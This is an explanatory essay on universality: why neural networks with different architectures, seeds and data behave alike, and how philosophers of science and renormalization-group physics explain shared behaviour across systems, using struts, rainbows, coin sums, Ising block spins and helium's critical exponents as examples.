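# Universality as explanation: when the details of a neural network do not matter

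## What does it mean to say that different neural networks behave alike?

Systems show universality when they share a large-scale behaviour despite differing in their small-scale details. Physicists use the word mainly for phase transitions. Near their critical temperatures and pressures, for instance, water and carbon dioxide follow curves of the same shape, although their molecules have little in common. Researchers now report similar agreement among artificial neural networks. Networks with different designs and different random starting values, and sometimes different training data, reach similar error rates, develop similar internal activity and, in a few well-studied cases, carry out similar computations. Philosophers of science have argued for more than two decades about what it takes to explain universality in physics. To apply their arguments to neural networks, we first need to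 specify which networks behave alike and in what respects.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. An image or a sentence enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of weights, sums the products and passes the sums through a nonlinear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer gives the output, for example a probability for each possible next word. Engineers choose the layout of these operations, called the architecture, before training. A convolutional network applies the same small patch of weights at every position in an image, while a transformer, the design behind most current language models, computes for each position a weighted mixture of the activity at other positions.

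*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep learning system by four components: architecture, data, task and learning rule. The data are the training examples. The task is a formula, the loss, that measures how badly the network does on those examples. The learning rule changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. In its simplest form, each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which it rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this many thousands of times. The seed is the number that sets a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in seed end with different weights. A trained network's representation of an input is the pattern of internal activity that the input produces, usually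 recorded one layer at a time.

A researcher can record every weight of a neural network at every step of training, and Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of understanding training to its complexity. A large network has billions of weights, and a second run produces different values for them. A complete account of one network would therefore describe only that network, unless something about it carries over to others.

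Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, uses the everyday example of rainbows (RG stands for the renormalization group, a technique for working out which details fade at larger scales). Raindrops differ in size and shape from one shower to the next, yet the bows keep the same spacings and intensities. He separates two questions about this. The first is why the rainbow now in the sky has the spacings it has, and the answer may have to mention the drops in this shower. The second is how bows in different showers can agree even though the drops differ.

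Optics explains part of this. Sunlight bends as it enters a drop, reflects off the back and bends again on the way out. For a spherical drop, the light returns at an angle 2φ to its incoming path, where φ = 2β − arcsin(n sin β), β is the angle of the ray to the perpendicular just inside the surface and n is the refractive index of the water. The light concentrates near the maximum value of 2φ, about 42°. This angle doesn't depend on the drop's radius, so a drop twice as wide sends its brightest light back in the same direction. It does depend on the refractive index, so sea spray, which has a higher one, gives a visibly smaller bow. In fog, with droplets under 0.05 mm across, diffraction smears out the colours and the bow is almost white. Ordinary showers, but not fog, belong to one universality class, which is a set of systems that share a behaviour because the differences between them don't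 affect it.

### What researchers report about networks

Fourteen researchers wrote the 2026 paper. They think a physics-like theory of training is emerging, and they count universal phenomena among five kinds of evidence for it. By this they mean three kinds of agreement between networks.

Different networks can behave alike in how well they perform. For some years researchers argued over whether convolutional networks or transformers were better at recognising images. Once the comparisons matched computing power, data and training recipe, the two did about equally well. The likeness is more striking in diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step from a random pattern. Transformers and UNets (a convolutional design) turn the same starting noise into nearly the same image. Kunin describes a related experiment in a conversation that Imbue, an AI company that supported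 the research, published with the paper. The two networks learned from different sets of pictures, but they still produced matching images from the same noise once the models and datasets were large enough.

Datasets also resemble one another. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no single learning strategy can generalize on arbitrary data, so a method that succeeds on photographs, speech and text must exploit something they share. Simon and colleagues list some candidates, including Zipf's law, by which word frequencies follow a power law in many languages, and the power-law spectra of many images and sounds. These regularities in the data may cause the other agreements.

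The remaining claim is that different networks learn similar representations. Researchers have found such similarity across seeds, widths and architectures, and in some studies between networks trained on images and networks trained on text. The similarity appears to grow as models get larger and better. Nobody yet knows how wide a range of networks this holds for, and the result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

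Neural networks can behave alike in some ways even though their architecture affects others. In *When Representations Align*, van Rossem and Saxe propose a theory of how representations develop in large, flexible networks and test it on several architectures. They report that many behaviours depend quantitatively on the architecture, but that some persist across architectures once the models are flexible enough.

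Simon and colleagues infer from these kinds of agreement that, if large models share mechanisms, the behaviour they share should depend mainly on the features they all have in common and should have a simpler description than any one model does. Kunin says in the Imbue conversation that this matters in practice because, without some universality, every model would need its own theory.

If the seed varies and the behaviour stays the same, then the choice of seed did not determine the behaviour, at least among the seeds tried. But present-day networks share many other features that could explain it. Nearly all of them learn by some version of gradient descent from random starting weights, and many learn from overlapping collections of internet data. The paper notes that universal phenomena have become more common as practice has settled on standard methods. Some of the agreement may therefore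 reflect a narrow sample of networks, and testing this would require training some unusual ones.

In the Imbue conversation, Josh Albrecht, Imbue's chief technology officer, raises a similar worry about the data. He objects that two networks could not converge if one had seen only red images and the other only blue ones, so the datasets must come from roughly the same distribution. Simon half agrees. He answers with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, on which different datasets are partial projections of one world, and mentions the image and text models, though he calls those experiments debatable. The inference survives Albrecht's point, but his point suggests that the common feature that explains the networks' agreement may be the source of their data. In that case, two well-trained networks agree because both represent the same source accurately.

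A shared behaviour can also have a different cause in each system. The paper compares universality in deep learning to renormalization in physics and to convergent evolution in biology, and the two analogies suggest different explanations. Under renormalization, small-scale details stop mattering at larger scales. In convergent evolution, species that face similar problems arrive at similar solutions, possibly by quite different routes, and the details of each route may matter a good deal. Agreement between networks is not enough to show which explanation applies.

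### Four levels of agreement

The conclusions we can draw from two networks behaving alike depend on which parts of their behavior match. The loosest match is in an aggregate curve, such as average loss plotted against training time or the amount of data. An average doesn't show which inputs a network got wrong. Two classifiers that each label 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly might give the same answer on every photograph, or they might disagree on 200 if they make no errors in common.

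Matching input-output behaviour is a more demanding standard, since the networks must give the same answer to the same input. The diffusion models come close to meeting it, but language models may not. In the conference abstract *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab trained language models with 1.7 billion weights that differed only in seed, in the order of the data or in the subset of data. The models assigned different probabilities to their outputs, though they grew more alike during training. So even the same training recipe did not produce the same function, and how alike two models are may depend on when training stops.

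Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have different representations. Consider a two-layer network with no nonlinear step, whose output for an input x is BAx, where A and B are weight matrices. The representation after the first layer is Ax. If we replace A with MA and B with BM⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, the output is BM⁻¹MAx, which equals BAx, but the representation becomes MAx. If M only reorders the units, few people would call the representations different. If M stretches one direction a hundredfold, inputs whose representations were close together may now be far apart. The nonlinear steps in real networks rule out most choices of M, but not reordering. In a network that replaces negative values with zero, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it also leaves the output unchanged.

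Claiming that two networks share a representation requires deciding which differences to ignore. Simon and colleagues leave the right choice of measure as an open problem. Asked whether networks share representations, Simon told Imbue he expects the answer to be yes for some versions of the question and no for others, and Kunin warned that quite dissimilar objects can look similar in high dimensions.

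The last level is the algorithm, the steps by which a network gets from input to output. Similar activity does not show that two networks share an algorithm either. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a unit that detects fur and another that detects the body of a dog. Their activity would rise and fall together on ordinary photographs, but a picture of a fur coat would tell them apart. Whether two networks run the same algorithm also depends on which differences count. *Towards Universality* (Wang et al., 2025) compares transformers with Mamba, a design that carries a running state along the text. Both contain induction circuits, which continue repeated patterns (after "A B" earlier in a text, a new "A" raises the probability of "B"), and these circuits have analogous structure. But Mamba stores the information about a word one position after that word, which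 the transformers do not do.

Similarity at one level does not always imply similarity at another. Networks that give identical outputs on every test input must have identical test scores, but two networks can run the same algorithm and still differ in their raw representations, since their units may be in a different order. Each claim therefore needs evidence at its own level. The 2026 inference has a gap here, because it supposes that large models share their mechanisms, while most of the evidence the paper reviews there concerns performance, outputs and representations.

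### Senses of the word

The word "universality" causes some of the trouble, because in physics it refers to a quantitative claim about a particular class of systems. Water's critical point, where the line between liquid and vapour ends, is at 647 K and 22.9 MPa, while carbon dioxide's is at about 304 K and 7.2 MPa. Close to those points the two substances behave identically, and so do some magnets, with the same critical exponent, the power with which a quantity varies near the transition. The physicist Leo Kadanoff proposed that phase transitions fall into a small number of classes, which depend on the dimension of the system and the symmetry of its ordered state. Batterman thinks stability is central to universality. Deforming the equations for nickel into those for iron doesn't change the behaviour near the transition, but going from a solid magnet to a two-dimensional film does.

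Universality can also mean something weaker. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a response on the forum LessWrong to the 2026 paper, distinguishes cases where small details do not matter from cases where similar behaviour is a sign of a consistent underlying cause. Apples fall at roughly the same rate in New York and in Paris because one law governs both. People who call some behaviour of networks universal often mean only that it has a consistent cause. That is enough to make a theory worth looking for, but it does not tell us which differences between networks can be ignored, or why.

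In interpretability, the study of the internal workings of trained networks, universality has yet another meaning. Olah and colleagues state it as the claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A feature is a quantity that the network computes from its input, such as the presence of a curve at a certain angle, and a circuit is a group of features with the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four image networks with different architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50) and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual objects. They called this evidence anecdotal at the time, and said that better evidence would show the same features, connected by the same pattern of weights, over several layers of several models. The claim involves no exponent or limit, and whether features or circuits are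 "analogous" is partly a matter of judgement.

Probability theory has universality theorems. The most familiar is the central limit theorem, which implies that the total of many independent coin tosses and the total of many die rolls, once rescaled, have distributions that approach the same bell curve. Similarly, for many different distributions of the entries, the statistics of a large table of random numbers approach one limit as the table grows. In these cases the similarity is proved rather than observed, and the conditions of the theorem specify which details do not matter. Some results about networks are of this type. When a layer keeps its random starting weights, two wide networks assign nearly the same degree of similarity to any pair of inputs. Simon and colleagues attribute this to the law of large numbers, since each such similarity is an average over many random units. Researchers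 have no such proof for most of the agreement they report between fully trained networks.

Universal approximation is different from universality, despite its name. Universal approximation theorems show that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. They establish that suitable weights exist, but not which function training will produce or whether two training runs will produce the same one. Because networks can represent so many different functions, it is surprising when trained networks agree.

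## Is explaining why many systems agree different from explaining one of them?

Batterman also asks his two questions about a plainer example than rainbows, the buckling of a strut, which is a bar that carries a load along its length. If we press on the ends of a thin strut, it stays straight until the load reaches a critical value, then bows sideways and collapses. *Euler's Buckling Formula*, from the school mathematics project NRICH, suggests trying this with a matchstick. As McKenna notes in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman uses the strut to show that the question "Why did it buckle?" is ambiguous. The person asking may want the causal details of that collapse, or may want to know why struts in general buckle at a critical load.

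Batterman (2004), in *Response to Belot's "Whose Devil? Which Details?"*, calls these type (i) and type (ii) questions. We can call them the single-case question and the pattern question.

An explanation of why one particular steel rod buckled might mention the last brick placed on top, a slight bend left over from manufacture and the direction in which the rod gave way. The explanation of why rods in general buckle at loads that follow the same formula comes from a short derivation by Leonhard Euler. Suppose a rod of length L, whose ends are free to turn, has bowed sideways by a small distance w at a point x along it. The load P now pushes off-centre and tends to bend the rod further, while the rod resists in proportion to its curvature. These effects balance when EI d²w/dx² = −Pw, where E is the stiffness of the material and I depends on the size and shape of the cross-section. The solutions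 are sine waves. Since w must be zero at both ends, the smallest load that allows a bow is P = π²EI/L², which Princeton University's *Buckling Instability* gives as the Euler buckling load.

A steel rod one metre long and one centimetre thick buckles at about 970 newtons, and a pine rod of the same size buckles at about 50. The same formula holds for both rods, with PL²/EI equal to π², or about 9.87, where P is the buckling load, L is the length, E is the stiffness of the material and I depends on the shape and size of the cross-section. Water and carbon dioxide likewise share a critical exponent but have different critical temperatures.

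The derivation shows that only one property of the material, E, affects the buckling load. However, it assumes that a single number can summarise how a material resists bending. Steel is made of crystals and pine of fibres, so we still need to explain why one number is enough for both, which is another pattern question.

### Can separate explanations add up to a general one?

Batterman holds that answering the single-case question for every rainbow would arguably still not answer the pattern question. His main target is the philosopher Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, on which we explain an event by deducing it from laws of nature and the particular conditions at the time. Hempel thought we could then speak "derivatively" of explaining rainbows in general, by giving an account that covers any instance.

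Batterman replies that each deduction starts from different conditions, such as a different shape of raindrop, and that a collection of deductions doesn't show which conditions we could have ignored. He thinks Hempel has the order backwards. We explain the pattern first, by learning why most of the details don't matter, and can then use that explanation to explain an instance.

The physicist Michael Fisher, whom Batterman quotes, imagined a computer large enough to solve Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, for a material near its phase transition. Fisher thought that even if the computer confirmed Kadanoff's proposal that the critical exponent depends only on dimension and symmetry, "one would still have no understanding of why this was the case".

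The computer's answer wouldn't explain why the details don't matter, as a pendulum illustrates. For small swings, a pendulum's frequency depends only on its length and on gravity. If we simulated a one-kilogram bob and a two-kilogram bob on equal strings, we'd get the same frequency twice without learning why. If we instead write the equation with a letter m for the mass, m multiplies both the force on the bob and its resistance to acceleration, so it cancels. This one derivation covers every such pendulum, whereas each simulation covers only the particular values it was run with.

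A pendulum's mass cancels exactly when we calculate its period, while the size of its swing drops out only as the swings become small. Hooker, reviewing Batterman's *The Devil in the Details*, similarly argues that we can sometimes show a detail is irrelevant without taking a limit, and gives the conservation of energy as his example.

### The ideal explanatory text

Cohnitz (2002), in *Explanations are like salted peanuts*, defends the view that a complete enough causal account leaves nothing out. He relies on the philosopher Peter Railton's idea of an ideal explanatory text, which would trace every cause that led to an event, describe every mechanism in full and derive every law involved from more basic ones. Nobody could write this text down, and it might be infinitely long. Real explanations are good to the extent that they give information about it.

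Cohnitz tests this against one of Batterman's own examples, the chaos game. A player starts at one corner of a triangle, rolls a three-sided die to choose a corner, moves halfway to that corner, draws a dot there and repeats. After many rolls the dots form a Sierpinski triangle, which has a triangular hole in the middle surrounded by three smaller copies of the whole figure.

An ideal text for one game would follow each roll from the throw to its result and derive the position of every dot. It would explain that game's picture, but not why games normally produce the same picture. Batterman explains this agreement with the strong law of large numbers, which implies that independent rolls produce the pattern with probability one. Railton's ideal text could not include this probability, because Railton allows probabilities only for fundamentally random processes, and Batterman and Cohnitz both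 treat dice as deterministic.

The details of a game stop mattering because each move halves the distance to a corner. Two games with the same rolls but different starting points are about a thousandth as far apart after ten moves as they were at the start. The last few rolls alone determine which small copy of the triangle holds the newest dot, so the whole pattern appears as long as every short run of results turns up eventually.

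Cohnitz replies that Batterman has picked the wrong kind of text. Railton's texts for single events were never meant to explain regularities, and Hempel had a separate model for regularities. Cohnitz says we can read the general claim about the game in three ways. If it is false, because dice don't really have probabilities, no theory should explain it. If it is shorthand for a more complex law without probabilities, someone who fully understood the mechanism could derive that law from other such laws. If it only reports how often the pattern has appeared so far, the separate texts joined together are enough.

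If the pattern is read as a report of frequencies, Batterman's opponents are partly right. If ten accounts each entail that a game produced the pattern, together they entail that all ten did. But we usually want to know more, because we expect the eleventh game to produce the pattern too, and we think the first ten would have done so even if the rolls had gone differently. For that, Cohnitz needs the law, and deriving the law is a different task from combining the ten accounts. So he has shown at most that single-case answers and pattern answers can be deduced from the same laws, not that single-case answers add up to a pattern answer. Batterman could partly accept this weaker claim.

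Railton suggested that proofs about typical behaviour tell us something about what a causal process could have done. If the ideal text includes such facts, it contains the answer to the pattern question, but it is then much more than a record of what happened.

### Keeping only what makes a difference

A better reply to Batterman starts from the fact that good explanations of single events already leave out some details. Strevens, in *Depth*, argues that an explanation should include only difference-makers, the factors that decide whether the phenomenon occurs, and omit those that affect only how it occurs. For the steel rod, we would omit the positions of the atoms and the direction of the bow, and keep only the fact that the load exceeded π²EI/L². We get the same statement for the pine rod, so one explanation seems to answer both questions. Strevens concludes that the explanation of a causal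 generalization and the explanation of any instance of it "invoke the same causal mechanism".

Rice (2022), in *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, disagrees, arguing that a feature can make a difference to one occurrence of a pattern but not to whether the pattern occurs in general. His cases include flocks of birds and colonies of bacteria, which show similar patterns of collective motion although their members get their energy in different ways. Strevens would keep wing muscles in the explanation of the flock, because birds need them to fly with it. He would also keep the whip-like tail that many bacteria turn to swim in the explanation of the colony, so the two explanations would still differ after trimming.

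Strevens could describe both features more abstractly, as means of propulsion. Rice answers that further abstraction isn't guaranteed to reveal a shared mechanism, and that it's trivial to say all systems are alike at some level of abstraction. Each is right about some cases. Strevens's method works for the struts because the trimmed explanations are identical. When they aren't, we need a separate reason to think the remaining differences don't matter. Whether an explanation that supplies such a reason is still causal is also disputed.

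Bradley, in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, offers a way for an explanation to be both detailed and general. Suppose a conductor is annoyed because Bob coughed, and anyone's cough would have annoyed him. Bradley splits the explanation into a fact and a conditional. The fact, that Bob coughed, should be as detailed as possible. The conditional, that if someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed, should have as few details as possible in its "if" part. This conditional is more informative than one about Bob alone, since it covers everyone. Bradley discusses only explanations of events, but his division fits Batterman's two questions well. The single-case question needs both parts, while the pattern question asks why the general conditional is true.

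Separate explanations of each system also leave open whether the systems agree by coincidence. McKenna raises the same worry about a simplified model in which particles hop about on a hexagonal grid. The model reproduces the flow of real fluids through a pipe, and he asks how we would know, without some account of why, that this is more than a "helpful coincidence". Some agreements are coincidences, but when one isn't, the separate explanations leave something out. To tell whether an agreement is a coincidence, we need to know what would have happened if the details had been different.

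### Ten networks with the same error

Suppose an engineer trains ten networks to classify photographs, all on the same 50,000 examples. Some are convolutional networks and some are transformers, and they differ in size, seed and training settings. On a test of 10,000 new photographs, each gets about 500 wrong, an error rate of 5%. The counts needn't match exactly, since by chance a network with a true error rate of 5% would typically get between about 478 and 522 wrong.

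We could use network 7's training log to explain why it reached 5% error. Its error stuck at 8% until the engineer reduced the step size, and then it fell to 5%. With a complete record of its weights and outputs, we could derive each of its 500 mistakes. That would fully answer the question about network 7 without mentioning the other nine networks. The log also illustrates Rice's point. Without the smaller steps, network 7 would have stayed at 8%, so the change was a difference-maker for that network. But if several of the others reached 5% without any such change, it can't explain why the networks agree.

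Suppose all ten networks reached 5% because they got the same 500 photographs wrong, and they got those wrong because someone had mislabelled them. Then any network that recognised the objects correctly would get 5% wrong, whatever its architecture or seed. The ten separate records would contain this explanation, because the wrong labels appear in all of them, and anyone who compared the records would find it. Cohnitz and Strevens would be right about these networks.

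If the networks' mistakes were instead independent, any two networks would share only about 25 of their 500. The ten records would list different errors, and combining them wouldn't show why the totals matched. A universality explanation would have to show that the error rate depends on something the ten networks share, such as the number and source of the training photographs, and not on their architecture, size or seed.

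Some of the evidence for this would have to come from networks outside the original ten. If it is true, new networks with unusual architectures should also reach 5% error, and halving the training set should raise the error by about the same amount for all the networks. A derivation in which size and seed cancelled out, as mass does for the pendulum, would be even stronger evidence. But the networks might also agree for another reason, such as the engineer stopping each run as soon as its error reached 5%.

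### What a general answer leaves unexplained

Explaining why many systems agree can improve our explanation of one of them. Batterman doesn't dismiss single-case explanations, but he thinks they are usually incomplete, because learning that an event is an instance of a general pattern helps explain it. If we knew why networks trained on this much data reach 5%, we could explain network 7's score by pointing out that it is one of those networks. We would also know that it would have scored about the same with another seed, which we can't learn from its training log.

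To apply the class's explanation to network 7, we would first need to know that network 7 belongs to the class. Princeton University notes that short, thick struts are crushed before they can buckle, so Euler's formula doesn't explain their collapse. If an eleventh network had an error of 12%, the explanation for the other ten would not apply to it. We would have to look at its own history, and might find a corrupted data file.

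Even for a system in the class, an explanation of why many systems agree covers only the behaviour they share. Hooker notes that to "explain an instance of universality" can mean explaining a system's detailed motion or explaining why the system is a case of the universal law, and he takes Batterman to mean only the second. Water's universality class explains its critical exponent but not its critical temperature. Euler's formula doesn't predict whether a strut will bow left or right.

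In the same way, we could not learn from the explanation of the shared 5% which photographs network 7 gets wrong, or why its error stuck at 8% for a while. If network 7 called every husky a wolf and the other nine did not, we would have to look for the reason in network 7's own weights and training. That mistake would matter more to anyone using network 7 to sort photographs of dogs than the error rate it shares with the others.

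## How does renormalization show that microscopic detail does not matter?

Renormalization is a way to find out which details of a system we can ignore. We replace the system's description with a coarser one, rescale it so that we can compare it with the original, and repeat. A detail stops mattering at large scales if its effect shrinks at every step. These calculations are usually long and approximate in physics, but we can do each step by hand in one case from probability theory.

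### Adding up random numbers

We score a coin toss as +1 for heads and −1 for tails, add two independent tosses, and divide by √2. The result is −√2, 0 or √2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. We then repeat the step with two independent copies of that result, and so on. After n steps we have combined 2ⁿ tosses. Jona-Lasinio's *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory* treats this procedure as a renormalization. Adding merges two variables into one, and dividing by √2 keeps the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, unchanged.

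We can follow the shape of the distribution through its cumulants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, defined by ln E[eᵗˣ] = κ₁t + κ₂t²/2! + κ₃t³/3! + …, where E means the average and x is the random quantity. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. When the variance is 1, the third is the skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth is the excess kurtosis, which compares its tails with those of a bell curve. Cumulants of independent quantities add, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The sum of two independent copies therefore has twice the r-th cumulant of one copy, and dividing the sum by √2 divides its r-th cumulant by 2^(r/2). One full step gives κᵣ → 2^(1−r/2) κᵣ. *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*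 (Ashworth, Liò and Caso, 2025) derives this formula before training small networks to imitate the step.

The variance (r = 2) stays the same. Skewness falls by a factor of √2 at each step, excess kurtosis falls by half, and the higher cumulants fall faster. The coin starts with a skewness of 0 and an excess kurtosis of −2. The waiting time until a radioactive decay, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, starts with a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6. Ten steps combine 1,024 copies, which makes skewness 32 times smaller and excess kurtosis 1,024 times smaller. The coin's excess kurtosis is then −0.002, while the waiting time has a skewness of about 0.06 and an excess kurtosis of 0.006. It would take a lot of data to tell the two distributions apart.

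Skewness, kurtosis and the higher cumulants are irrelevant parameters, because their effect shrinks under repeated renormalization. The mean is a relevant parameter, since it grows by a factor of √2 at each step. A mean of 0.01 becomes 0.32 after ten steps, and only a mean of exactly zero stays the same. A bell curve centred on zero is a fixed point, because its only nonzero cumulant is its variance, which each step leaves unchanged. There is one such fixed point for each variance, so the coin and the waiting time end with the same width only because we gave them the same variance at the start.

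The cumulant calculation assumes that all the cumulants exist, but the central limit theorem needs only a finite variance, and proving it under that weaker assumption takes more work. Jona-Lasinio shows that a small distortion of the bell curve fades at the rates 2^(1−k/2), for k above 2, and notes that a complete proof must also cover larger distortions.

If the variance is infinite, the bell curve is no longer the limit. The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve but has tails so heavy that its variance is infinite. The sum of two independent Cauchy variables follows the same curve at twice the width. Dividing by √2 leaves it √2 times wider, so it is 32 times wider after ten steps. Dividing by 2 instead gives the original curve back exactly. *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* (Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues, 2010) shows that changing the divisor gives new fixed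 points, the Lévy stable laws, and works out which distributions move towards them. *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem* (Amir, 2019) reaches the same laws by a less rigorous argument and uses nearly the same procedure for the largest of many random numbers, which has three universality classes. Coin tosses would shrink to zero if we divided by 2 at each step, so we have to choose a suitable rescaling before we can see any shared behaviour.

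### When the parts depend on one another

The coin tosses were independent, but neighbouring atoms in a magnet influence one another. Jona-Lasinio shows the effect of this influence in a simplified model. We start with bell-curve variables of variance 1 and merge them in pairs as before. After the n-th merger, we multiply the probability of each total x by a factor proportional to e^(s(c/2)ⁿx²), which favours large totals, as if the variables tended to line up. The number s is the strength of this tendency and rises as the temperature falls. The number c, between 1 and 2, determines how quickly the tendency weakens from one merger to the next.

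With c = 1.5, the variance approaches 1/(1 − 6s), which is 1 when s = 0 and 10 when s = 0.15. The limit is a bell curve in both cases, so the dependence changes only its width. But at the model's critical point, s = 1/6, the variance grows by a third at every step and has no limit. To get a stable distribution there, we have to divide by about 1.63 at each step instead of √2.

At the critical point, a fourth-order distortion, which makes the tails heavier or lighter, changes by a factor of 2/c² per step. With c = 1.5 the factor is 0.89, so the distortion fades. With c = 1.3 it is 1.18, so the distortion grows and the system moves towards a different fixed point, which isn't a bell curve. For independent variables, the same kind of distortion halves at every step. So the shape of the tails may be irrelevant near one fixed point and relevant near another.

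### Eight fluids on one curve

In 1945 the physicist E. A. Guggenheim plotted the densities of liquid and vapour against temperature for eight fluids, including neon and xenon. As Batterman describes, the eight curves fell onto one when Guggenheim divided each density by the fluid's critical density and each temperature by its critical temperature. Physicists call this data collapse. In these rescaled units, the gap between the two densities is about (7/2)(1 − T)^(1/3), according to the University of Rhode Island lecture note *Law of corresponding states*. Neon's critical temperature is −229 °C and xenon's is 17 °C, but at 1% below the critical temperature (about 0.4 degrees for neon and 3 degrees for xenon), the gap is about 75% of the critical density for both.

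The density gap is an example of an order parameter, a quantity that is zero on one side of a transition and nonzero on the other. In a magnet, the order parameter is the magnetization, and in an alloy of two metals, it measures how regularly the two kinds of atom alternate. Near the transition, the order parameter varies as ε^β, where ε is the fractional distance from the critical temperature and β is a critical exponent. Moving eight times closer to the critical temperature reduces the order parameter to 50% if β is 1/3, to 35% if β is 1/2, and to 77% if β is 1/8. According to Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*, β is about 0.33 for fluids, for alloys of two metals and for magnets whose magnetization can point only along one axis.

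Guggenheim's fluids share the factor 7/2 as well as the exponent, which is more than universality requires. *Critical-point universality and fluids* (Levelt Sengers, Hocken and Sengers, 1977) puts data from five fluids, including helium and water, onto one curve, but gives each fluid two scale factors of its own. Putting data onto one curve is less impressive the more freely we can stretch each system's axes, since we can make any two straight lines through the origin coincide by rescaling one of them.

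### Blocks of spins

Fluids turn milky near their critical points because patches of higher and lower density grow large enough to scatter light. The correlation length measures the size of these patches. It is normally about the range over which two molecules interact, but it grows without limit as the fluid approaches its critical point. Patches of liquid then contain patches of vapour, which contain smaller patches of liquid, and so on down to the molecules. The intuitive reason for universality, according to Levelt Sengers and colleagues, is that the patches contain so many particles that the details of how two particles interact don't matter.

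Kadanoff's block-spin method uses the Ising model, a grid of arrows, called spins, that point up or down and have lower energy when neighbours agree. We divide a grid of 81 spins into nine blocks of nine and replace each block with one spin that points the way most of its members do. We then shrink the grid so that the new spins are as close together as the old ones were, and choose interaction strengths that make the new model behave as much like the old one as possible. This gives us another grid of spins, with a new formula for its energy, and we can block it again. Batterman notes that the choice of averaging rule hardly matters.

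Each block is three spins wide, so each step divides the correlation length by three. A correlation length of 81 spacings shrinks to 1 in four steps, and the large patches are gone. At the critical point the correlation length is infinite, so it stays infinite however many times we block, and the energy formula may settle at a fixed point. Formulas that move to the same fixed point describe systems in the same universality class. Only an infinite grid has an infinite correlation length, and philosophers dispute whether the explanation depends on this idealization.

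Fixed points also explain why systems in a class share their exponents. Suppose that grouping a system into blocks of width b multiplies its small distance from the critical temperature, ε, by bʸ. The correlation length ξ, measured in grid spacings, falls by a factor of b, so ξ(ε) = b ξ(bʸε). If ξ varies as ε^(−ν), this equation holds only when ν = 1/y. The growth rate y is a property of the transformation near the fixed point, so every system that moves to that fixed point has the same y and the same ν. The exponent β depends on both y and the growth rate of the magnetic field. Temperature and magnetic field are the only relevant parameters near the Ising fixed point, so two exponents determine all the others.

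*Minimally subtracted six loop renormalization of O(n)-symmetric φ⁴ theory and critical exponents* (2017) estimates ν at about 0.630 for the three-dimensional Ising class, so each blocking by a factor of three multiplies ε by about 5.7. Its figures also imply that the most persistent irrelevant parameter shrinks to about 40% of its value in the same step. After five steps, ε is about 6,000 times larger and the irrelevant parameter is about 1% of what it was.

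### Turning one material into another

Kadanoff described universality by considering a continuous change from one material to another. In a simple Ising magnet, only nearest neighbours interact. We can add an interaction between next-nearest neighbours, with strength λ relative to the first, and raise λ gradually from 0 to 1, which changes the critical temperature. If m₀(h, ε) is the magnetization at λ = 0 as a function of the magnetic field h and the distance ε from the critical temperature, then universality implies that the magnetization at any other λ is a·m₀(bh, cε). The numbers a, b and c depend on λ, but the function m₀ doesn't. The exponent β stays the same because multiplying ε or the magnetization by a constant doesn't change a power.

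Some continuous changes take a system out of its universality class. Kadanoff's list of possible changes included going from the Ising model to the Heisenberg model, whose spins can point in any direction in space, and Batterman points out that this changes the exponent. The change alters the symmetry of the order parameter. Batterman therefore argues that an explanation of universality must show both why the behaviour survives most changes in microscopic detail and why the class depends on dimension and symmetry.

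A real system can also appear to be in the wrong class if experiments stop too far from its critical point. Levelt Sengers and colleagues describe a Heisenberg magnet whose spins have a slight bias toward one axis. Far from the critical point, the bias is too weak to matter, and the magnet behaves like any other Heisenberg magnet. But renormalization amplifies the bias, so the magnet behaves like an Ising magnet close to the critical point.

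### Which class does helium belong to?

Superfluid helium shows how easily a physicist or philosopher can make this mistake with good data. Batterman gives a table of β values from a 1971 publication by Kadanoff. It lists 1/2 for mean-field theory, which ignores fluctuations, 1/8 for the two-dimensional Ising model, and values between 0.315 and 0.359 for three systems in three dimensions. He concludes that carbon dioxide and xenon at their critical points, superfluid helium, and the three-dimensional Ising magnet belong to one class because their exponents agree within experimental error.

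Liquid helium flows without friction below about 2.2 K. Physicists now put this superfluid transition in a different universality class from the liquid–vapour critical point, one it shares with some magnets. The superfluid's order parameter has two components, like an arrow that can point anywhere in a plane, whereas the liquid–vapour order parameter, the density gap, is a single number. *Bootstrap and Amplitudes* (2020) states that the two transitions are in different classes, with ν at about 0.67 for the superfluid and 0.63 for the liquid–vapour point. The 2017 six-loop calculation gives β = 0.3260 for the Ising class, which includes the liquid–vapour point. In *The critical exponents of the superfluid transition in He4*, Campostrini, Hasenbusch and colleagues calculate β = 0.3486 ± 0.0001 for the superfluid's class.

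| Transition | Components of the order parameter | β in Batterman's table | β calculated for its class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional Ising magnet | 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Three-dimensional Ising magnet | 1 | 0.315 | 0.326 |
| Liquid–vapour (carbon dioxide, xenon) | 1 | 0.35 | 0.326 |
| Superfluid helium | 2 | 0.359 | 0.349 |

In Batterman's table, the fluids' exponents are closer to helium's than to the Ising magnet's, so sorting the three by exponent alone would wrongly group the fluids with helium instead of the Ising magnet. The modern values are also close. If ε falls by a factor of 100, the order parameter falls by a factor of 4.5 in the Ising class and 5.0 in helium's class, so a measurement with a 10% error could not distinguish the two classes.

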